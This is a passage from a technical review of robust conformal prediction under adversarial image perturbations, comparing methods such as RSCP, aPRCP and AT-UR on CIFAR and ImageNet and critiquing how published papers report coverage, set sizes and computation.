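| CIFAR-10, attacked | 26.7% | 68.96% | 67.84% | 65.18% | 57.34% | 44.41% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 71.03% | 64.58% | 58.06% | 50.73% | 39.0% | 25.57% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 12.19% | 41.17% | 41.95% | 40.82% | 33.68% | 23.56% |

Running ordinary conformal prediction on the noise-trained network under attack would separate the effect of averaging the score from the effect of the training. Coverage near 27% would mean that the averaging causes the higher coverage, and coverage near 87% would mean that the training does. The supplement's text doesn't report this run. It reports a test of RSCP on a clean-trained network, which shows how smoothing depends on the network's training but not how a noise-trained network performs without smoothing.

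The closest published substitute comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who used noise-trained networks for every method in their main test under attack. Ordinary conformal prediction stayed below 80% coverage on all three datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with σ = 0.125, ranked the true label first for 67.80% of attacked images. Because its clean accuracy was below the 90% coverage target, the calibrated sets should nearly always include the top label, so coverage was probably at least 68%.

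If that estimate is right, noisy training accounts for 40 to 50 points of the 60-point gap between 27.27% and 86.78%, and averaging the score accounts for most of the rest. The split is approximate because the noise levels in the two papers differ. Averaging also makes a proof possible, a benefit that the coverage figure doesn't measure.

The supplement's test of Cauchois and colleagues' method supports the same conclusion. That method raises the threshold, yet its coverage was below 90% on the two networks trained with little noise. Ordinary conformal prediction uses a lower threshold, which can only reduce coverage, so it would also have missed its target on those networks.

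A network trained on lightly noised images would have been a fairer baseline for RSCP. On CIFAR-10, training with noise of σ = 0.0625 lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 42 points. Someone who wanted the best result from ordinary conformal prediction would pick that network over one trained on clean images or the σ = 0.25 network that RSCP used.

The noise level can also put RSCP at a disadvantage. Gendler and colleagues recommend setting σ to twice the attack budget in both training and smoothing, and found that RSCP's sets on CIFAR-100 grew when σ was smaller. Ghosh and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with σ equal to the attack budget. They report that RSCP's coverage exceeded 95% and that aPRCP's sets were more than 10 labels smaller than RSCP's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Part of that gap may come from the mismatched noise and part from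 aPRCP's weaker guarantee.

Set size depends on architecture even when the training is the same. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 classified 69.82% of attacked images correctly and ResNet-110 classified 65.18%, yet Gendler and colleagues report larger sets for VGG, with the bigger gap on CIFAR-100. They also tested a ResNet-110 trained on SmoothAdv images, using the same attack budget and σ in training as in the test. With the averaged score and an unraised threshold, this model gave smaller sets than the one with plain noisy training. Its coverage was slightly higher with HPS and slightly lower with APS, and still missed the target.

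### Higher accuracy under attack with larger sets

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of adversarial training, which researchers usually rank by accuracy under attack. Standard adversarial training (AT) trains the network on attacked images. TRADES adds a penalty when the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ, and MART gives the training images unequal weights. The figures below are for APS sets under AutoAttack, calibrated on attacked images.

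| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy, attacked | CIFAR-10 set size | CIFAR-100 accuracy, attacked | CIFAR-100 set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 47.75% | 2.54 | 24.89% | 14.29 |
| TRADES | 50.52% | 2.49 | 26.31% | 12.22 |
| MART | 48.66% | 3.07 | 27.41% | 15.26 |

MART had higher accuracy than AT on both datasets, but also larger prediction sets. The same was true on Caltech-256 (everyday objects) and CUB-200 (bird species). On CIFAR-10, part of the difference in average set size comes from MART's higher coverage (94.56%, compared with 93.25% for AT), but 1.3 points of coverage seem unlikely to explain the whole difference of half a label.

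A network can do this because meeting a 90% coverage target depends heavily on the images it misclassifies. AT ranked the true label first for under half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. For most of the others, the set had to include labels further down the ranking, and top-label accuracy doesn't measure how far down. Liu and colleagues also found that TRADES and MART spread their probabilities more evenly over the labels than AT did, which tends to enlarge APS sets.

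They say in their summary that TRADES and MART both raise accuracy and substantially enlarge the prediction sets. The AutoAttack results don't support this for TRADES. It had higher accuracy and smaller sets than AT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, though the 0.05-label reduction in set size on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between runs. On CUB-200, it had lower accuracy and larger sets than AT.

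The results fit the claim better under 100-step PGD. With that attack, TRADES had higher accuracy than AT on CIFAR-10 (53.07% against 50.17%) but also larger sets (3.31 labels against 3.10), and the gap in set size was wider on CIFAR-100. PGD is the more informative test because AutoAttack probably left many of these images unchanged. Rankings of training methods by set size should therefore be reported with the attack used.

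### The score changes the size before any attack

Zargarbashi and colleagues use the name TPS for HPS, and others use THR, which can make two tables look less alike than they are. These versions use the label's probability, or its negative, instead of one minus the probability, but all of them give the same sets. The name APS, however, covers different procedures. For example, Liu and colleagues first rescale the network's probabilities to make them more realistic, which changes the APS sets.

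APS sets are usually larger than HPS sets on clean images, and they remain larger with smoothing. For RSCP without the finite-sample correction, Yan and colleagues report average set sizes of 2.108 labels with HPS and 2.751 with APS on CIFAR-10, and 16.64 and 51.72 on ImageNet. A paper that used HPS for its own method and APS for a rival could therefore report sets about a third the size on ImageNet, even if its method were no better.

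The finite-sample correction can reverse this order. With the correction and PTT, the transformation that pushes scores away from the threshold, the results of Yan and colleagues were:

| Dataset and error bound | HPS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Hoeffding | 26.06 ± 15.48 | 21.96 ± 1.06 |
| ImageNet, Hoeffding | 1,000 ± 0 | 94.66 ± 130.97 |
| ImageNet, Bernstein | 59.12 ± 135.87 | 70.87 ± 3.69 |

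The numbers after ± are standard deviations over 50 random splits. On ImageNet with Hoeffding's inequality, PTT worked only with APS. The large standard deviation for APS is consistent with one split whose prediction sets contained all 1,000 labels and 49 splits whose sets averaged about 76 labels.

HPS appears to have failed narrowly. Its prediction sets contained every label in all splits under Hoeffding's inequality, but apparently in only one split under Bernstein's. Its threshold therefore probably lay between 0.64 and 0.72 in nearly every split, since those are the points at which the two bounds begin to admit every label. The APS threshold was evidently a little lower.

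A few bad splits also strongly affect the CIFAR-100 figures. The average of 26.06 labels and standard deviation of 15.48 are consistent with two splits whose prediction sets contained all 100 labels and 48 splits that averaged about 23, close to the average for APS. Neither score is clearly better on CIFAR-100, although their averages differ by four labels.

### Extra images and smaller datasets

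PTT needs 500 additional labelled images for its ranking step. Yan and colleagues fairly added these to the baseline's calibration set, so both methods had 5,250 labelled images on CIFAR-10. The extra 500 make little difference at that scale, but they would be a large addition for someone with only about 205 calibration images, as in the RCP1 and BinCP comparison, because they would more than triple the labelled images needed.

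Pretraining adds far more data. Liu and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that other researchers had already trained on attacked ImageNet images, but in a side experiment they started from random weights. Under the same kind of PGD attack on CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training gave prediction sets averaging 33.43 labels from random weights and 23.79 with pretraining. The two runs also differ in training length and in how they split the test images, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap of almost 10 labels. The paper's new training loss shrank the sets by about 3 labels from random weights and about 1 with pretraining.

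Gendler and colleagues give a lower bound on coverage for when the threshold is not raised. They use the calibration images twice, first to set the threshold and then to calculate the bound, which can invalidate the guarantee. Massena and colleagues call this a subtle error, similar to overfitting, and say that the CAS paper repeated it. Their own version estimates coverage on a separate set of labelled images, so a valid bound requires more data.

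Gendler and colleagues and Yan and colleagues randomly split the held-out images 50 times but used one trained network per setting, so their standard deviations measure variation between splits but not between training runs. Liu and colleagues trained each network three times and split the images five times for each trained network, so their results capture some of both kinds of variation.

#### TinyImageNet and mini-ImageNet

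Several papers replace ImageNet with a reduced version. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide, and mini-ImageNet has 100 classes. Set sizes on either can't be compared directly with those on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, lip-rcp's sets on ImageNet averaged 111 labels, more than the 72 in VRCP's smaller sets on TinyImageNet, but they ruled out about 889 labels, compared with about 128 for VRCP.

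Dividing prediction set size by the number of classes doesn't make results comparable across datasets. Many of ImageNet's extra classes are easy to exclude for a given picture, so the share of labels in the set tends to fall as classes are added. ImageNet's larger images also require more computation. A cropped ImageNet picture has about 12 times as many values as a TinyImageNet picture, and Massena and colleagues note that the computation needed for verification grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. A verifier that handles TinyImageNet may be unusable on ImageNet, as VRCP was.

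### Counting the computation

The number of network passes per image depends on how many noisy copies the method uses, not on the number of classes, because one pass gives the probabilities of all labels. RSCP on CIFAR-10 uses 256 copies of each image, both in calibration and at test time. Gendler and colleagues cut this to 64 on ImageNet because their graphics card ran out of memory.

RSCP's reported results barely changed beyond 256 noisy copies of each image, because the method left out the sampling error. Once Yan and colleagues accounted for that error, the size of the prediction sets depended heavily on the number of copies. A number of copies large enough to measure coverage under an attack can be far too small to prove a coverage guarantee.

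Running times can hide these differences. Gendler and colleagues timed a single image on one graphics card, feeding in the noisy copies either one by one or all together:

| Dataset and number of copies | Ordinary | RSCP, one by one | RSCP, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 0.019 s | 4.92 s | 0.031 s |
| CIFAR-100, 256 | 0.018 s | 5.94 s | 0.031 s |
| ImageNet, 64 | 0.098 s | 1.13 s | 0.436 s |

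RSCP takes only 1.6 times as long as the ordinary method on CIFAR-10, despite needing 256 times as many passes, because it processes the copies together. (The paper's text gives 3 to 4 times, which matches none of the three datasets.) A single small image leaves most of a graphics card idle, and the copies fill the unused capacity. A server that already processes many images at once has little idle capacity, so RSCP's running time there would be much closer to 256 times as long. The number of passes is therefore a better basis for comparison than the time for one image.

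Calibration is done only once, so a method that limits its extra computation to calibration needs far fewer passes through the network when there are many test images. With 5,000 calibration images and a million test images, aPRCP needs 640,000 passes for calibration and a million for testing, while RSCP needs about 257 million in total. VRCP's calibration-time variant also avoids extra computation at test time, but CAS has to score many noisy copies of every test image.

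Training has its own costs, which a count of passes at test time leaves out:

- For CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on 50,000 images for 164 epochs (complete passes through the training images), or 8.2 million training examples. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, CAS uses that many forward passes on 820 images, although training also needs a backward pass for each example.
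- Liu and colleagues used a 10-step PGD attack on every training batch, so each of their 60 epochs cost about as much as 11 ordinary ones.
- RCT, the retraining step of Yan and colleagues, took about 95 minutes on two graphics cards for the last layer alone. The same kind of training without noise took about 50. PTT needs no training and adds about 10% to the time for computing scores.

Tuning multiplies the computation required. For every training method, Liu and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of five learning rates and three values of weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small. They also tuned one more setting for their own method. Even a small advantage from extra tuning can matter when the reported gains are a label or less.

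### The same network for every method, or the best network for each

An experimenter can run every method on one network or choose a suitable network for each. With a shared network, differences in set size come from the conformal methods. A shared network is the right choice for someone who has a classifier and can't retrain it, and for a researcher who wants to know which bound is tighter.

Testing every method on the same network can still favour one of them, and choosing that network to suit one method largely decides the result. Smoothing does badly on a network trained without noise, as in the VRCP comparison. Ordinary conformal prediction produces larger sets on clean images when the network was trained with heavy noise than it would with a more accurate network.

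Choosing the best network for each method compares complete systems. This helps someone building a classifier from scratch, but it can't show which part of the winning system made the difference. The 27.27% and 86.78% figures are a reasonable comparison of this kind, except that nobody had looked for the best network for the ordinary method. Such a comparison is fair only if each system gets the same training data and a similar budget for training and tuning, and if the experimenter chooses the networks using images outside the calibration and test sets.

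If every method were run on every network, readers could compare methods on each network and compare systems by each method's best result. Gendler and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tested RSCP and the method of Cauchois and colleagues on four ResNets, trained with σ from 0 to 0.25. RSCP reached 90% coverage on all four. The other method reached it only on the network trained with the most noise, where RSCP's sets were smaller with HPS and the same size with APS. Testing only one network would have shown either the other method's success or its failures, but not both.

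## What a reported coverage figure shows

Researchers report two kinds of coverage under attack: coverage they measured and coverage they proved. Both are evidence about *worst-case coverage*, the coverage that remains when an attacker finds the most damaging permitted change to every image. Nobody can compute that directly for a large network, but apart from sampling error it lies between the other two:

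certified coverage ≤ worst-case coverage ≤ coverage measured under any one attack

Coverage under a tested attack is an upper bound on worst-case coverage because the attacker could choose a different attack. Suppose a method has a valid proof of at least 90% coverage and keeps 96% coverage under PGD. Its worst-case coverage is then between 90% and 96%. This range could narrow if a stronger attack lowered the upper bound or a tighter proof raised the lower bound. Without a valid proof, the lower bound is zero.

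Measured coverage above the target doesn't prove that a certificate is valid. For example, RSCP's measured coverage stayed above 90% under attack even though its guarantee didn't account for the error in its estimated averages. Coverage clearly below the certified level, however, would mean that the proof is wrong, the code doesn't match the proof, or the attack exceeded the perturbation budget.

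One experiment reports such a shortfall. Ghosh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with NATTACK, which learns a probability distribution around an image and draws altered images from it. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.125, they found that RSCP missed the coverage target and only their own method, aPRCP, reached it. RSCP's inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, so the result isn't explained by the reason they give, which is that RSCP needs a specially designed score. An attack that exceeded the ℓ2 budget, a coding error or RSCP's uncorrected sampling error could each explain it. Measuring the ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images would quickly show whether the attack exceeded the budget.

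### The worst case for ordinary conformal prediction

Gendler and colleagues also derived a certificate that doesn't require a higher threshold. It is a lower limit on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction under attack, and it holds for any score that an attack can raise by at most a known amount M.

Let q be the usual threshold. An attack raises the true label's score by at most M, so the true label stays in the set whenever its clean score is at most q − M. Coverage under attack is therefore at least the probability that the true label's clean score is at most q − M, which Gendler and colleagues estimate from the calibration scores.

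The nine calibration scores in the first section had a threshold of 0.60. If M is 0.25, a label with a clean score of 0.35 or less stays in the prediction set under attack. Six of the nine calibration scores are that low, so the lower limit on coverage under attack is 6/10, or 60%.

The estimate isn't quite a valid guarantee, because it uses the same calibration images to set q and to count the safe scores. Another draw of nine images might have eight scores below the cut-off and give 80%. Coverage averaged over all calibration sets is a fixed number, so a limit that varies with the draw will sometimes exceed it. Massena and colleagues trace the error to a lemma that holds only for a coverage level fixed in advance. But with 5,000 calibration images, the random error in the count is typically below one percentage point.

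Gendler and colleagues applied the limit to their noise-averaged score with the usual threshold, the set-up whose measured coverage was 86.78% on CIFAR-10. They plot the limit without giving its values and describe it as close to the measured coverage on all three datasets. They suggest that a better attack might narrow the gap. A tighter bound on the score might also narrow it by raising the limit.

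Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly plot guaranteed coverage next to measured coverage for RCP1, which scores a single noisy copy of each image. If the defender calibrates for 90% coverage and ε/σ is 0.5, their formula guarantees about 78% under attack. They call this guarantee very conservative because it uses no information about the scores or the images.

#### Limits that hold for every budget at once

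Massena and colleagues avoid using the calibration images twice by adding a separate evaluation set of m labelled images. Their audit leaves the prediction sets of ordinary conformal prediction as they are and works as follows:

1. Calibrate on clean images as usual to get the threshold q.
2. For each evaluation image, use the network's Lipschitz limit to bound the highest score that any permitted change could give the true label. The share of images for which this is at most q estimates the lower limit on coverage.
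3. Do the same with the lowest possible score to estimate the upper limit.
4. Widen both limits to allow for sampling error, using the binomial distribution.

The upper limit in step 3 is the highest coverage possible after any alteration, including one designed to help the defender. It does not show how far an attacker can reduce coverage, so a user worried about attacks needs only the lower limit.

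Checking many budgets would normally require a separate allowance for error at each one, and there are infinitely many budgets. Massena and colleagues get around this because the lower limit can only fall as the budget grows. They check it at up to m − 1 budgets, chosen so that the true curve drops by at most 1/m between neighbouring ones, and treat the upper limit similarly. (The proofs in their appendix add this 1/m to the error allowance, while the theorem in the main text omits it. With 5,000 images it is only 0.02 percentage points.)

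Covering every budget increases the allowance for sampling error only slightly. The evaluation used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed a one in 10,000 chance that the limits fail. If 85% of the images pass step 2, the allowance is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a single budget. The result also applies to the particular threshold the defender will use, whereas the ordinary guarantee averages over all possible calibration sets.

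On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz limits were less pessimistic than those from the verifier CROWN, although the two methods used different networks. Massena and colleagues plot these limits but don't show measured coverage under attack, so the gap between the two is unknown.

Gaps between measured and certified coverage are easier to find for methods that raise the threshold. Under PGD, coverage for VRCP, the verifier-based method of Jeary and colleagues, was 3 to 10 points above the certified 90%. Published coverage for lip-rcp on ImageNet is 97.4%, but Massena and colleagues mention no attack in that test. If the images were clean, the extra 7.4 points don't show that the proof is loose, because an attack could lower coverage by that much.

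### What the probability ranges over

A 90% coverage guarantee can mean different things for different methods. In the table, δ is the change to the image, and g is an attack chosen before calibration.

| What the guarantee covers | What is at least 1 − α | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Every change within the budget | P(Y ∈ C(X + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) | RSCP+, CAS, BinCP, VRCP, lip-rcp |
| Every change, averaged over the method's own noise | the average over images of the smallest P(Y ∈ C(X + δ)) that any permitted δ gives, where P is over the noise | RCP1 |
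| Most random changes | P(Y ∈ C(X + δ)), with δ drawn at random | aPRCP |
| One known attack | P(Y ∈ C(g(X, Y))) | ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on attacked images |

A method that satisfies the top row also satisfies the others, as long as the random changes and the known attack stay within the budget. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose that for every image, 1% of random changes remove the true label from the prediction set. Coverage over random changes is 99%, but an attacker who can find the harmful changes reduces coverage to zero.

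### aPRCP and random changes

Ghosh and colleagues designed aPRCP for the third row. They describe it as taking a quantile of quantiles:

1. Choose a number s between 0 and α, and set α̃ = 1 − (1 − α)/(1 − α + s).
2. Make 128 random changes to each calibration image, all within the budget, and score the true label after each change.
3. For each image, keep the score that a share 1 − α̃ of its 128 scores do not exceed.
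4. Sort these n values and take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + s)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.
5. Score each test image once, and include every label at or below the threshold.

The proof multiplies two probabilities. A share 1 − α + s of images have a step-3 value at or below the threshold. For each of those images, at least a share 1 − α̃ of random changes leave the true label in the set. The product of these two shares is 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and s = 0, the threshold has to cover every random change for 90% of images. With a larger s, it has to cover more images but a smaller share of the changes to each.

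The theorem assumes exact quantiles, but 128 random changes give only estimates. The main experiment with random changes also seems not to meet the theorem's conditions. It uses α̃ = 0.1 with a 90% target, which requires s = 0.1. Step 4 then sets the threshold to the (n+1)-th smallest of n values, which is infinite, so every prediction set would contain all the classes. The published sets are much smaller, so the runs probably used a smaller s. At s = 0.09, the largest value in the appendix, the theorem guarantees 89.1% coverage.

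A simpler way to get the same guarantee is for the defender to make one random change to each calibration image and run ordinary conformal prediction, which needs no quantile of quantiles. A test image with a random change of the same kind is exchangeable with the calibration images, so coverage is at least 90%.

#### Why random changes are so much milder

A random change spreads its length over thousands of directions, few of which affect the network's output much. On CIFAR, where an image has 3,072 values, a random change typically moves the image in the most damaging direction by only about 1/55 of the change's length, and on ImageNet by about 1/388. A threshold that allows for random changes can therefore be much lower than one that allows for attacks, which makes the prediction sets smaller. Ghosh and colleagues prove that with the best choice of s, the threshold for their requirement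 is never higher than the one for the worst case.

"Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction", which introduced aPRCP, tested random image changes on networks trained on clean images. With the APS score, RSCP's prediction sets averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. aPRCP's sets were about 20 labels smaller, and its coverage was closer to the target. RSCP was at a disadvantage because the networks were trained without noise, and its guarantee is also much stronger.

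In the test under attack, aPRCP's coverage was within 2 points of 90%, much closer than that of ordinary conformal prediction or RSCP. This does not establish that aPRCP achieves worst-case robustness without large sets, because the attacks were not equally suited to the methods. Ghosh and colleagues used PGD against ordinary conformal prediction and SmoothAdv against aPRCP. SmoothAdv targets scores averaged over noisy copies, but aPRCP, as they define it, scores the test image only once, so plain PGD would have been a better match and might have lowered its coverage further.

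Another of their experiments suggests that the random changes contribute little to aPRCP's advantage over ordinary conformal prediction. They calibrated on CIFAR-100 with random changes of up to 0.125, 0.25 and 1.0, and found negligible differences under an attack of 0.125. If changes eight times as large barely affect the threshold, most of the advantage must come from elsewhere, probably from the higher level 1 − α + s in step 4 and the less suitable attack. Running ordinary conformal prediction at that higher level, under the same attack, would show how much the random changes add.

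Ghosh and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for test-time noise that differs somewhat from the calibration noise. It doesn't cover attackers, who choose a specific change rather than drawing one from a similar distribution. Massena and colleagues therefore list aPRCP as not certifiable without assumptions about the attacker.

### How much coverage varies by chance

Even a valid 90% guarantee rarely produces exactly 90% in an experiment. The calibration images vary, and so do the test images.

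For one calibration set of n images, take the coverage over an unlimited supply of clean test images. If the scores have no ties and the images are independent draws, this coverage follows the distribution

Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉

Replacing each score with its percentile among all possible images shows why. The percentiles of the calibration scores are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and coverage is the percentile of the threshold. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so its percentile is the k-th smallest of n such random numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

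Its variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). Testing on only m images adds about α(1 − α)/m. For a 90% target, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

| Calibration images | Test images | From calibration | From testing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

In a single run with 5,000 calibration images and 5,000 test images, coverage of 89% is weak evidence against a 90% certificate because it is less than two standard deviations below the target. Coverage of 87% would be strong evidence because it is five standard deviations below. With only about 205 calibration images, as in the RCP1 tests on CIFAR-10, the random choice of calibration images alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so even 87% could be due to chance.

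Published error bars may leave out part of this variation. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, the paper that introduced the OPSA attack, reports 88.24% ± 0.36 on CIFAR-10 for the BETA-AT network. At that coverage, 8,000 test images alone would produce an error bar of 0.36. Nearly all the other error bars in the table match the same calculation, so they evidently omit the variation from the 2,000 calibration images. Including it puts the figure a little over two standard deviations below 90%, rather than almost five. The table has more than 60 coverage figures, so a few this low are not surprising.

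#### Fifty splits of the same images

Gendler and colleagues averaged coverage over 50 random splits, which reduces the effect of any one split, but all 50 runs used the same network and the same pool of 10,000 CIFAR images. Any two test sets of 5,000 images have about 2,500 in common, and each image, however difficult, appears in about 25 of the 50 test sets.

When the calibration and test images are both clean, coverage averaged over many random splits approaches 90% for any network and any pool of 10,000 images, as long as no scores are tied. This is because coverage in each split depends only on how the split divides the ranked scores. An average near 90% can therefore help check the code, but it gives no information about the network.

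With clean calibration images and attacked test images, the reported coverage depends on which images are in the pool. For a true coverage near 27%, the choice of 10,000 images alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and more reshuffles don't reduce it. Treating the 50 splits as separate experiments, each with 5,000 new test images, would understate it at about 0.09 points. Both figures are negligible beside a fall from 90% to 27.27%, but the difference between them is important when two methods are half a point apart.

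### What the average can hide

On CIFAR-10, a method could have 100% coverage for nine classes and 0% for the tenth, and its average coverage would be 90%. An attacker who cares only about the tenth class would then succeed every time. The certificates in the table of guarantees allow this because they all average over images.

The main published results by class under attack are for CIFAR-10, in the supplement of Gendler and colleagues. With the usual threshold and the noise-averaged HPS score, coverage varied greatly between classes and tended to be too low for classes 2 to 5 (birds, cats, deer and dogs in the dataset's standard order). APS kept coverage steady and close to the target in every class by giving the classes sets of different sizes, whereas the HPS sets had nearly the same size throughout. The supplement shows these results in a chart without exact values.

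Coverage per class is harder to measure on the datasets with more classes. Testing on half of the held-out images leaves about 500 images per class on CIFAR-10, 50 on CIFAR-100 and 25 on ImageNet. Even if every ImageNet class had a true coverage of 90%, about ten of the 1,000 classes would show 72% or less by chance.

#### Coverage by set size

Another check groups the test images by the size of their prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed the *size-stratified coverage violation* (SSCV):

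SSCV = the largest value, over all size groups, of |coverage in the group − (1 − α)|

If coverage were 90% for every image, it would also be 90% in every size group, and SSCV would be zero apart from sampling error. A high value can mean that small sets miss the true label far more often than users expect.

Bao and colleagues report that under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, BETA-AT had 91.39% coverage, an average set size of 75.10 labels and an SSCV of 0.90 ± 0.29. With a 90% target, an SSCV of 0.90 is possible only if no set in some size group contains the true label. On clean images, the same network had the same coverage to two decimal places, but an SSCV of 0.40. The large standard deviation suggests that the worst group contains very few images, perhaps only one.

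A medical example without any attack shows how small such groups can be. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), one method had 93.21% coverage overall but only 60% on sets with more than one label. Only 10 of its 17,778 sets were of this kind, and six of them contained the right answer. If the true coverage were 90%, coverage measured on ten images would have a standard deviation of more than 9 percentage points.

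SSCV also depends on how the experimenter chooses the groups. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) uses five groups on ImageNet (0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 labels) and warns that other divisions give inconsistent values. Merging a small, badly covered group with a large one can make the violation almost disappear. An SSCV value is therefore hard to interpret without the group boundaries and the number of images in each group.

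A method can have a low SSCV and still have poor coverage on some kinds of images. If every prediction set had eight labels, there would be only one size group, so SSCV would be near zero whenever average coverage was near the 90% target. The sets could still omit the true label for every picture of a cat.

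## What a reported set size shows

Lowering the threshold shrinks prediction sets but also reduces coverage, so a set size means little without the coverage. In the main experiments of Gendler and colleagues, ordinary conformal prediction produced smaller sets under attack than RSCP on all three datasets. With the HPS score, those sets contained the true label for only 27% to 38% of the images.

### Matching measured or certified coverage

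A fair comparison of set sizes holds coverage equal, but the conclusion can depend on whether that means measured or certified coverage. Suppose two methods both certify 90% coverage under attack, and experimenters measure 93% for method A and 98% for method B. Method B probably has larger sets because its proof is looser. Its users get more labels per set, and the extra coverage isn't guaranteed. Lowering B's threshold until it also measured 93% would hide this drawback and void the certificate. Certified methods should therefore be compared at the same certified coverage, where any difference in size is a fair result. Methods without a valid proof should be compared at the same measured coverage, because that is the only coverage their users get.

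PTT, the score transformation of Yan and colleagues, makes prediction sets smaller almost only when the threshold is raised to allow for an attack. Comparing methods at the same measured coverage would probably remove most of this advantage, but PTT still gives smaller sets to users who need that allowance.

Comparing set sizes also requires matching perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the certified sets of RSCP+ with PTT averaged 2.152 labels at an ℓ2 budget of 0.125, 3.269 at 0.25 and 5.559 at 0.5.

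### AT-UR: smaller sets with lower coverage

Liu and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training to produce smaller prediction sets. They call it AT-UR, for uncertainty-reducing adversarial training. It changes the training loss in two ways, which they tested separately and together:

- AT-EM adds 0.3 times the entropy of the network's probabilities to the loss. This pushes the network to concentrate its probability on a few labels.
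- AT-Beta gives each training image a weight that depends on where the network ranks the true label. In one of their settings for CIFAR-100, the weight is 1 when the true label ranks first, almost 5 when it ranks third or fourth, and close to 1 again near the bottom. The idea is that images with the true label in first place need no extra attention, and those with it far down are probably hopeless.

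The table gives average set sizes, with coverage in brackets. AT is standard adversarial training, and the target coverage is 90%.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 2.54 (93.25%) | 14.29 (91.99%) | 23.79 (90.45%) | 6.19 (93.32%) |
| AT-EM | 2.45 (92.36%) | 13.29 (91.87%) | 22.05 (90.35%) | 6.21 (93.23%) |
| AT-Beta | 2.50 (91.96%) | 11.61 (91.24%) | 22.64 (90.10%) | 5.21 (92.71%) |
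| Both | 2.50 (92.06%) | 11.78 (91.13%) | 22.53 (90.40%) | 5.34 (92.87%) |

On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, AT-Beta's sets were 2.68 labels (19%) smaller than AT's, but its coverage was 0.75 points lower. Some of the reduction in size must come from the lower coverage.

The variation between the 15 runs gives a rough idea of how much of the 2.68-label difference in set size comes from the difference in coverage. AT's coverage had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, and its set size had one of 0.59 labels. A higher threshold increases both coverage and set size, so if changes in the threshold caused all of this variation, each extra point of coverage would add about one label. The difference in coverage would then explain about 0.7 of the 2.68 labels, or roughly a quarter. The true share could be smaller, because differences between the trained networks also make set size vary.

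On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 0.09 labels per point of coverage. AT-Beta's sets were 0.04 labels smaller than AT's, but its coverage was 1.29 points lower, which could explain the whole reduction. Lower coverage could also explain nearly all of AT-EM's reduction of 0.09 labels.

#### What the coverage–size curves add

Plotting set size against coverage makes such estimates unnecessary. Liu and colleagues multiplied each network's threshold by 200 values between 0.9 and 1.1, and recorded the coverage and average set size each time. They report that AT-UR produces smaller sets on average than AT over a wide range of coverage levels, not just at 90%.

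These curves support a real gain, but they use PGD, so they can't show how much of the AutoAttack gap would remain at equal coverage. Under PGD, the coverage levels were already close, and AT-Beta's sets on CIFAR-100 were only 5% smaller than AT's. AT-EM's were 7% smaller, which reverses the two methods' order under AutoAttack.

AT-Beta's advantage over AT is probably larger under AutoAttack than under PGD because AutoAttack leaves many images unchanged. On CIFAR-100, AT-Beta's sets were 16% smaller than AT's on clean images, 19% smaller under AutoAttack and 5% smaller under PGD. AT-EM had no advantage on clean images.

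Liu and colleagues' claim that their method consistently beats AT at different attack budgets on Caltech-256 holds for AT-EM but not for AT-Beta. At 8/255, AT-Beta reduced the average set size from 43.20 labels to 35.39, but at 16/255 its sets averaged 142.17 labels, compared with 136.86 for AT. The difference at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, so AT-Beta's advantage seems to disappear against strong attacks.

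#### Coverage too high for chance

Liu and colleagues don't explain AT's 93.25% coverage on CIFAR-10, which is too far above the target to be chance. In their other tables, the same network's coverage rose as the test images became easier, from 90.55% under PGD to 97.42% on clean images, which may help explain the result.

This pattern would appear if Liu and colleagues had calibrated the threshold on PGD images and reused it for the AutoAttack and clean images, although they describe attacking the calibration and test images in the same way. It would also appear if they had not allowed empty sets, because APS returns empty sets mainly when the network is very confident, which happens more often on clean images. In either case, the AutoAttack sets are probably larger than a true 90% target requires, and the excess may differ between training methods.

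### Improvement ratios

Yan and colleagues summarise their results as improvements of 4.36 times on CIFAR-10, 5.46 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. In all three cases the baseline, RSCP+ with the original score, returned every label, so the ImageNet ratio is 1,000 divided by 59.12.

An improvement ratio is weak evidence for a new method if the baseline returns every label. On ImageNet, a program that ignored the image and returned 900 random labels would also meet a 90% target, and its sets would be 1.1 times smaller than the baseline's. The new method's ratio also depends on computing power. If the baseline still returned every label, the ratio would be 1 with 128 noisy copies of each image and 97 with 1,024.

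The ratios are much smaller against a baseline that works. Without the finite-sample correction, PTT reduces RSCP's set size by a factor of just under 2 on ImageNet and about 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

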